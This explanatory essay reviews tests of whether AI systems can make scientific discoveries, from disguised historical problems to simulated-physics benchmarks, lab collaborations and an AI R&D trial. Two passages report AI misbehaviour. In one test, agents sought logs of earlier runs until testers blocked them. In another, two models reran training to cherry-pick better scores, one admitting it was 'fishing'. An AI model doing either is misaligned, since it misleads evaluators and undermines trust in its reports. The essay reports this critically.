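Today's leading models reason much better than the historical ones, but their training text covers relativity. Researchers can try to disguise the problem so that a model won't recognize it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports an experiment in which a 20-billion-parameter model had to pick which of two explanations reinterpreted the evidence in a new way. One pair was Einstein's account of fast-moving objects and Lorentz's ether theory. The model chose correctly in 87% of 60 trials when the researchers named the episodes, but only 48% when they replaced every name, which is no better than guessing.

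Unlike the other historical episodes, the model got relativity right every time, even when it was disguised, because the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) identifies the theory whatever the symbols are called. General relativity's equations would probably be just as hard to disguise.

In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, the computer scientist Panchekha disguised Kepler's problem. He simulated thirty years of observations of a sun and a planet, as seen from another planet, and told ChatGPT Pro that the data came from a "nanocircuit". After 67 minutes, the model had found a description equivalent to planets moving in circles around the sun, but it had not found that the orbits were ellipses. When Panchekha told it the answer, the model agreed that the data supported that answer.

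Kepler knew he was studying planets, and he knew Copernicus's theory, so in that respect his task was easier than the model's. Panchekha concedes that not telling the model the measurements were angles on a sphere may have made the task too hard. The test was also a single attempt. The newest OpenAI model his post mentions is GPT-5, which several stronger models have since replaced.

Another approach is to test a modern model on discoveries made after its training ended. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and changes to DNA that would produce a given pattern of gene regulation. An answer counted as a discovery only if it exactly matched a result too recent for the model to have seen.

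The models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared only once. Many one-off facts in a dataset suggest that many other true facts are missing from it, so a model whose probabilities match the data will give more weight to statements it has never seen, some of which are true. By the same reasoning, if a birdwatcher has seen 100 birds, and 20 of them belonged to species seen only once, the next bird has roughly a 20% chance of belonging to a new species.

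Uzunoglu and colleagues prove a limit on this, which is roughly

share of outputs that are discoveries ≤ β × (m + c)

Here m is the share of training documents that state a fact found in no other training document, c measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct ones, and β is the highest chance that any single plausible new statement has of being true. If m is 20%, c is zero and β is 50%, at most 10% of the model's statements can be discoveries. A model that makes discoveries this way also makes mistakes. If each plausible guess has a one in ten chance of being true, the model will produce nine false statements for every discovery, and someone has to check which statements are true.

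These results show that models can find new facts of a familiar kind in existing data. For example, finding a new material with a requested property is useful, but it doesn't require a new theory of matter.

### What a pass or a failure would show

The existing record was enough for Einstein. If an AI trained only on a clean record up to 1906 also found the theory, that would show that a machine can make this kind of conceptual leap by learning passively from data. It would be strong evidence that an oracle could make major discoveries in theoretical physics. It wouldn't show that the same method could explain Alzheimer's disease, because the necessary measurements may not exist.

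A failure wouldn't show that discovery requires experiments either. It would more likely mean that the model was too weak, that its text was too poor, or that its training didn't reward looking for deeper laws. It could also mean that Zahavy is right and Einstein knew something from lifting and dropping things that reading alone couldn't have taught him. So far the models have been too weak for their failures to show which explanation is right.

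Testers could learn more by including discoveries that text from before the cutoff couldn't support. Nobody in 1910 had evidence that mercury loses its electrical resistance at about 4 degrees above absolute zero. If a model with a 1910 cutoff gave that temperature, its training data almost certainly contained later text. Testers could also ask models with several cutoffs for the same theory, to see which publications a model needed to produce it.

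A system that matched Einstein would only equal one of the best human scientists. To show that it was better, it would have to find the theory from an earlier record than he had, or discover something that nobody has discovered yet. A proposed later stage of the Einstein Test takes the second approach, giving a system all current knowledge and having it look for new breakthroughs. The testers would have no known answer to compare with, so in most sciences somebody would have to do new experiments to find out whether the system was right.

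## Tests of AI systems that design their own experiments

Researchers can test whether an AI can make new discoveries, and still know the right answer, by inventing a world and writing its laws themselves. No training text contains those laws, so the AI has to find them by experiment.

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) contains 22 such worlds, each a computer simulation of moving particles. In one, the attraction between particles fades exponentially with distance. In another, ten invisible particles pull on the visible ones. The AI is told only that the laws may differ from ours. In each round it chooses where to put test particles, how fast they start and when to measure them, and the simulator returns their positions and velocities with random error added. The AI can also propose a law and have a program fit the law's constants to the data. After at most 16 rounds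 it must submit an explanation in words and a program that predicts how particles will move.

An attempt must meet two standards to pass. The program's squared error on new paths must be less than 10% of the variation in those paths, and another language model, using criteria that people wrote, must give the explanation at least 9 out of 10. The second standard excludes wrong laws that happen to predict well. In one world, for example, the open model Qwen3.5 submitted an inverse-square law that predicted the test paths almost perfectly, but its explanation scored 5 out of 10 because the true force weakens more slowly with distance.

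Claude Opus 4.7 passed 11 of the 22 worlds at least once in five attempts, and GPT-5.5 passed eight. On a single attempt, Claude Opus 4.7 passed about 26% of the worlds and GPT-5.5 about 22%. None of the other nine models passed more than two worlds, even with five attempts.

### Chosen and random experiments

Wiemann and colleagues also ran a version in which the computer picked the particles' starting positions at random, while the AI still saw the results and proposed laws. Both leading models did better with their own experiments. Opus 4.7 kept improving as its limit rose from two rounds to 16, while GPT-5.5's pass rate and explanations hardly improved after four. The open models did about as well with random experiments as with their own, so their choices seem to have added little.

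The random experiments were still interventions, because the computer placed the particles and set them moving. The comparison therefore measures the value of choosing among interventions, and doesn't show how an AI would do if it only watched particles that nobody had placed. It also doesn't show whether an AI must carry out its own experiments. The AI sent the simulator a list of settings that a person could have typed in, so an oracle could have done everything these models did if a laboratory ran the experiments it proposed.

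Two attempts by Opus 4.7 on the same world show how much the choice of measurement period can matter. The force in that world alternates between attraction and repulsion in a cycle of four time units. In one attempt, the model detected that the particles' velocities were oscillating, requested measurements over much longer periods and found the law in four rounds. In the other, it guessed an ordinary attractive force after the first round and then measured only very short periods. The force weakens by only about 1% in the first tenth of a time unit, so the results kept agreeing with the wrong guess. The model submitted that guess after five rounds, with 11 still available.

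### Several hidden rules at once

Real-world systems usually follow more than one unfamiliar rule. Rowstron and Chadha built a system called Albert to explore five invented worlds, each with about five hidden rules. The worlds are based on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Albert divides the work among several copies of a language model. One copy proposes hypotheses, another picks which to test, and a third operates the simulated instruments without changing the plan. Albert can run for up to 24 hours.

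With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one of the causal relationships. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found every causal relationship but only two of the chemistry rules. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in ecology, genetics or physics, and those worlds included some rules that no tested model found.

These scores are generous, because Rowstron and Chadha ran each model three times per world, counted only its best run and didn't subtract points for false rules. An AI that reported three true rules and ten false ones would have scored the same as one that reported only the three true ones, even though a scientist would have to check 13 rules instead of three.

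In early trials, some agents looked for the logs of previous runs instead of doing new experiments. Rowstron and Chadha had to block access to the logs to keep the test fair. Outside a test, reading them would have been sensible, since old results are often the easiest evidence to get.

The NewtonBench benchmark has 324 tasks based on altered versions of familiar laws. Leading models solved roughly 30% of the complex tasks, and Wiemann and colleagues report that even minimal noise halved performance. Another benchmark, PhysGym, has 97 physics problems and varies how much the AI is told beforehand, such as what the variables mean. This lets researchers distinguish the AI's inferences from its prior knowledge.

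AI agents can also get good results without reasoning well. Martiño Ríos-García and colleagues examined records of AI agents' reasoning in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the records and changed their views in response to contradictory results in only 26%. Both problems occurred even when the agents reached the right answer.

### Noticing that something is wrong

In both DiscoverPhysics and Albert, the AI is told that there are laws to find. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models without telling them this. They put each model in a simulated room with balls and boxes that it could push, throw and drop, and told it only to explore. The model could also build simple instruments, such as a pendulum or a weighing platform. One room followed ordinary physics, and 14 others each had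 one altered law. A report counted as a discovery only if it stated the law correctly and supported it with experiments.

GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in seven of its 42 runs (16.7%), and the other 11 models made none. Claude Opus 5 stated the correct law as often as Astra made discoveries, but its reports never met the standard of evidence.

Astra's best experiments distinguished between two explanations. In one room, a red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided, and changed back when they collided again. The balls might have been exchanging colours, or each might have been switching to the other colour regardless of the colour of the ball it hit. Astra tested this by colliding two red balls, which would both turn blue if each ball switched colour. Both stayed red, which supported the exchange explanation.

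In another room, an unseen force pushed the red ball north but stopped for a while after anyone pushed or threw something. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Astra both saw the ball start moving by itself. Gemini continued with the tests it had already planned, while Astra postponed its next test and measured the delay.

Yang and colleagues then changed the conditions for Astra:

| Condition | Runs with a discovery |
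|---|---|
| Free exploration, up to 100 turns | 16.7% |
| Told to look for altered laws and given a clue | 28.6% |
| Up to 500 turns, no clue | 14.3% |
| Up to 100 turns, no building of instruments | 4.8% |

Raising the turn limit didn't help, because Astra usually stopped after about 40 turns anyway. Instruments and clues seem to have helped more, but each difference was only five runs out of 42, so chance could explain part of it.

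In the room with ordinary physics, about 36% of the reports from all 12 models claimed a strange law or gave an explanation that the experiments didn't support. In one report, a model concluded that a grey tile was more slippery than the rest of the floor because a ball had rolled further on it. But the ball was already moving before each push, and not always at the same speed.

### Real laboratories

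Simulated experiments avoid practical problems such as spilled samples and running out of a chemical. In several projects in 2025 and 2026, AI systems chose experiments on real materials, and people or robots usually did the physical work.

In May 2025 the non-profit FutureHouse described Robin, an AI system that looked for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature and proposed helping certain cells in the retina to clear away debris. It suggested drugs, people tested them on cells, and Robin analysed the results and suggested what to try next. This led to ripasudil, an existing eye drug that FutureHouse says nobody had proposed for the disease. Robin also suggested measuring gene activity, which pointed to a gene that helps cells get rid of fats. The result still needs testing in patients. People carried out the experiments that Robin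 suggested, which is almost exactly the arrangement that proponents of oracles have in mind.

OpenAI and the company Red Queen Bio reported a similar arrangement in December 2025. GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard method for copying pieces of DNA, people tested them, and the best combination was 79 times as efficient as the original.

In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory and asked it to lower the cost of making a protein without living cells. Over six rounds the robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the cost fell to 40% below the previous best. Since there were only six rounds, a person could have carried the results back to the model each time without adding much delay. The saving alone doesn't show how much GPT-5's choices contributed. Measuring that would require a second search of the same size in which something else picked the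 mixtures.

An earlier project shows that a laboratory can produce results faster than its software can interpret them correctly. In 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported making 41 new materials out of 58 attempted in 17 days. Outside chemists re-examined the data and concluded that none of the 41 was new. They argued that the software had misread X-ray measurements, and that many of the products were known materials whose atoms were arranged less regularly than the software assumed.

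### Experiments on AI itself

AI research should be an easier field for an AI because the experiments run on computers and need no robots. They are still real experiments, since nobody can calculate in advance how well a new training method will work.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a new way to train a language model. Each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, worth thousands of dollars. The researchers compared the AIs' methods with one that people had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper describing that method.

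Judged generously, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training slower, and with equal training time it achieved only 15%. The improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the better scores. If luck typically moves a run's score up or down by one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true score, even if the method is useless. The models' reasoning shows they knew that reporting the better scores would inflate their results, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A large budget for experiments can therefore produce more misleading evidence as well as more useful evidence.

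The comparison is demanding because the published human method is one that worked, and many other human attempts presumably failed. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper during training, and in a separate experiment Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 its text. None of the three matched the original result, so a lack of ideas wasn't the only problem.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws a similar conclusion from two case studies. According to the paper, agents now make progress on research tasks where success is easy to check, but in much of AI research it isn't easy to check.

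### Access, choice or inference

An AI can fail because it can't run enough experiments, because it runs the wrong ones, or because it draws the wrong conclusions from the results. Wiemann and colleagues sorted 50 attempts in which the two leading models had failed to predict the paths accurately, giving each attempt one main cause:

| Main cause of failure | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never considered the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |
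| Program broke down when particles came very close | 2 | 8 |
| Experiments didn't separate rival explanations | 8 | 1 |
| Program didn't match the model's own reasoning | 5 | 0 |
| Mistook a real effect for noise | 4 | 0 |
| Ignored signs that the law fitted badly | 2 | 2 |
| Stopped experimenting too soon | 3 | 0 |

Wiemann and colleagues say in their discussion that too little experimentation was the primary cause of failure. But Opus 4.7 sorted the 50 failures by main cause and attributed only 12 to badly chosen experiments or stopping early. The exact numbers may be somewhat unreliable because a model did the sorting, and some of the failures were its own.

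The causes also overlap. One world contained three kinds of particle, one of which repelled what the other two attracted. In all ten attempts, the models assumed that every particle pulled equally. They could have tested this by releasing a probe close to a single particle, but a model that hasn't thought of different kinds of particle has little reason to try it. In the world with invisible particles, Opus 4.7 once measured an acceleration 6.7 times as large as the visible particles could explain, and attributed the difference to noise and chaotic motion. It already had the deciding evidence, and another experiment would have helped only if it had taken the first result seriously.

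These systems seem to be limited at least as much by their ability to come up with the right hypothesis and judge the evidence for it as by the number of experiments they can run. In these simulations, the leading models often stopped with experiments still available, and in Epoch AI's test, 3,000 hours of computing didn't produce a good method. Access to experiments also matters, as Astra's results without instruments suggest, and a model can't find a new drug without somebody to test it.

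Some researchers therefore leave only part of the work to the language model. In *Model Discovery Agent*, the language model proposes theories, while ordinary statistical software weighs them against the data and picks the experiment for which their predictions differ most. If the best theory predicts a new result badly, the software prompts the language model for more theories. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) also picks experiments that separate rival laws. On one simulated chemical reaction, after 15 experiments, *LLM-AutoSciLab* proposed a formula in which the rate rose with roughly the 26th power of the temperature. *Model Discovery Agent* found the true exponential relationship, along with some unnecessary extra factors, and its error was about 20 times smaller. On another reaction *LLM-AutoSciLab* was more accurate, so choosing experiments that separate theories doesn't guarantee a good theory.

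### The comparison that is missing

None of these tests shows whether a model does better by designing its own experiments than by using a large archive of other people's results. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* They collected 118 problems from current research in six fields and gave 14 models two versions of each. In one version, the model received a fixed set of real scientific data and had to find a formula that predicted new data. In the other, it started with no data and chose which measurements to request from a simulator. The simulator followed a published formula that the researchers had altered.

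With fixed data, GPT-6 beat the best published formula on 59% of the problems whose formula no model could recite from memory. This is further evidence that models can find useful regularities in existing data, although a formula that fits well can still be scientifically wrong. For example, one model's best-fitting formula for a nuclear physics problem included a peak that doesn't exist.

When GPT-6 chose its own measurements, it recovered the complete altered law in 42% of the problems. The average across all the models was about 12%. Memory helped the models find the published part of a law but not the part the researchers had added. All 14 models recovered the standard formula for how a substance absorbs light, but none recovered the complete altered version.

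The 59% and the 42% don't show which arrangement is better, because the problems and the scoring differed. The fixed data included measurements, observations and the output of scientific simulations. Those problems had no single correct formula, and the model was scored on its predictions. In the other version, the simulator followed one particular law, and the model was scored on recovering that law.

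A fairer test could give four copies of the same model the same DiscoverPhysics world, the same computing power and the same two standards for passing. The first copy would design its own experiments for 16 rounds. The second would receive all of the first copy's results but choose no experiments. The third would receive results from thousands of random experiments, and the fourth would receive recordings of particles that nobody had placed or pushed.

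If the second copy did as well as the first, the benefit would come from well-chosen data, whoever chose them. If it did worse, the first copy would have benefited from testing its own ideas, as people did when they learned to sort shapes. The third copy's results would show how many random experiments can replace 16 rounds of chosen ones, and the fourth's would show how much a model can learn without any interventions. Researchers would need to repeat the test in many worlds, because the answer probably depends on how rare the deciding observation is. Random measurement times would soon reveal a force that keeps changing direction, but random starting positions might seldom put a probe close enough to a single particle to show that the particle repels it.
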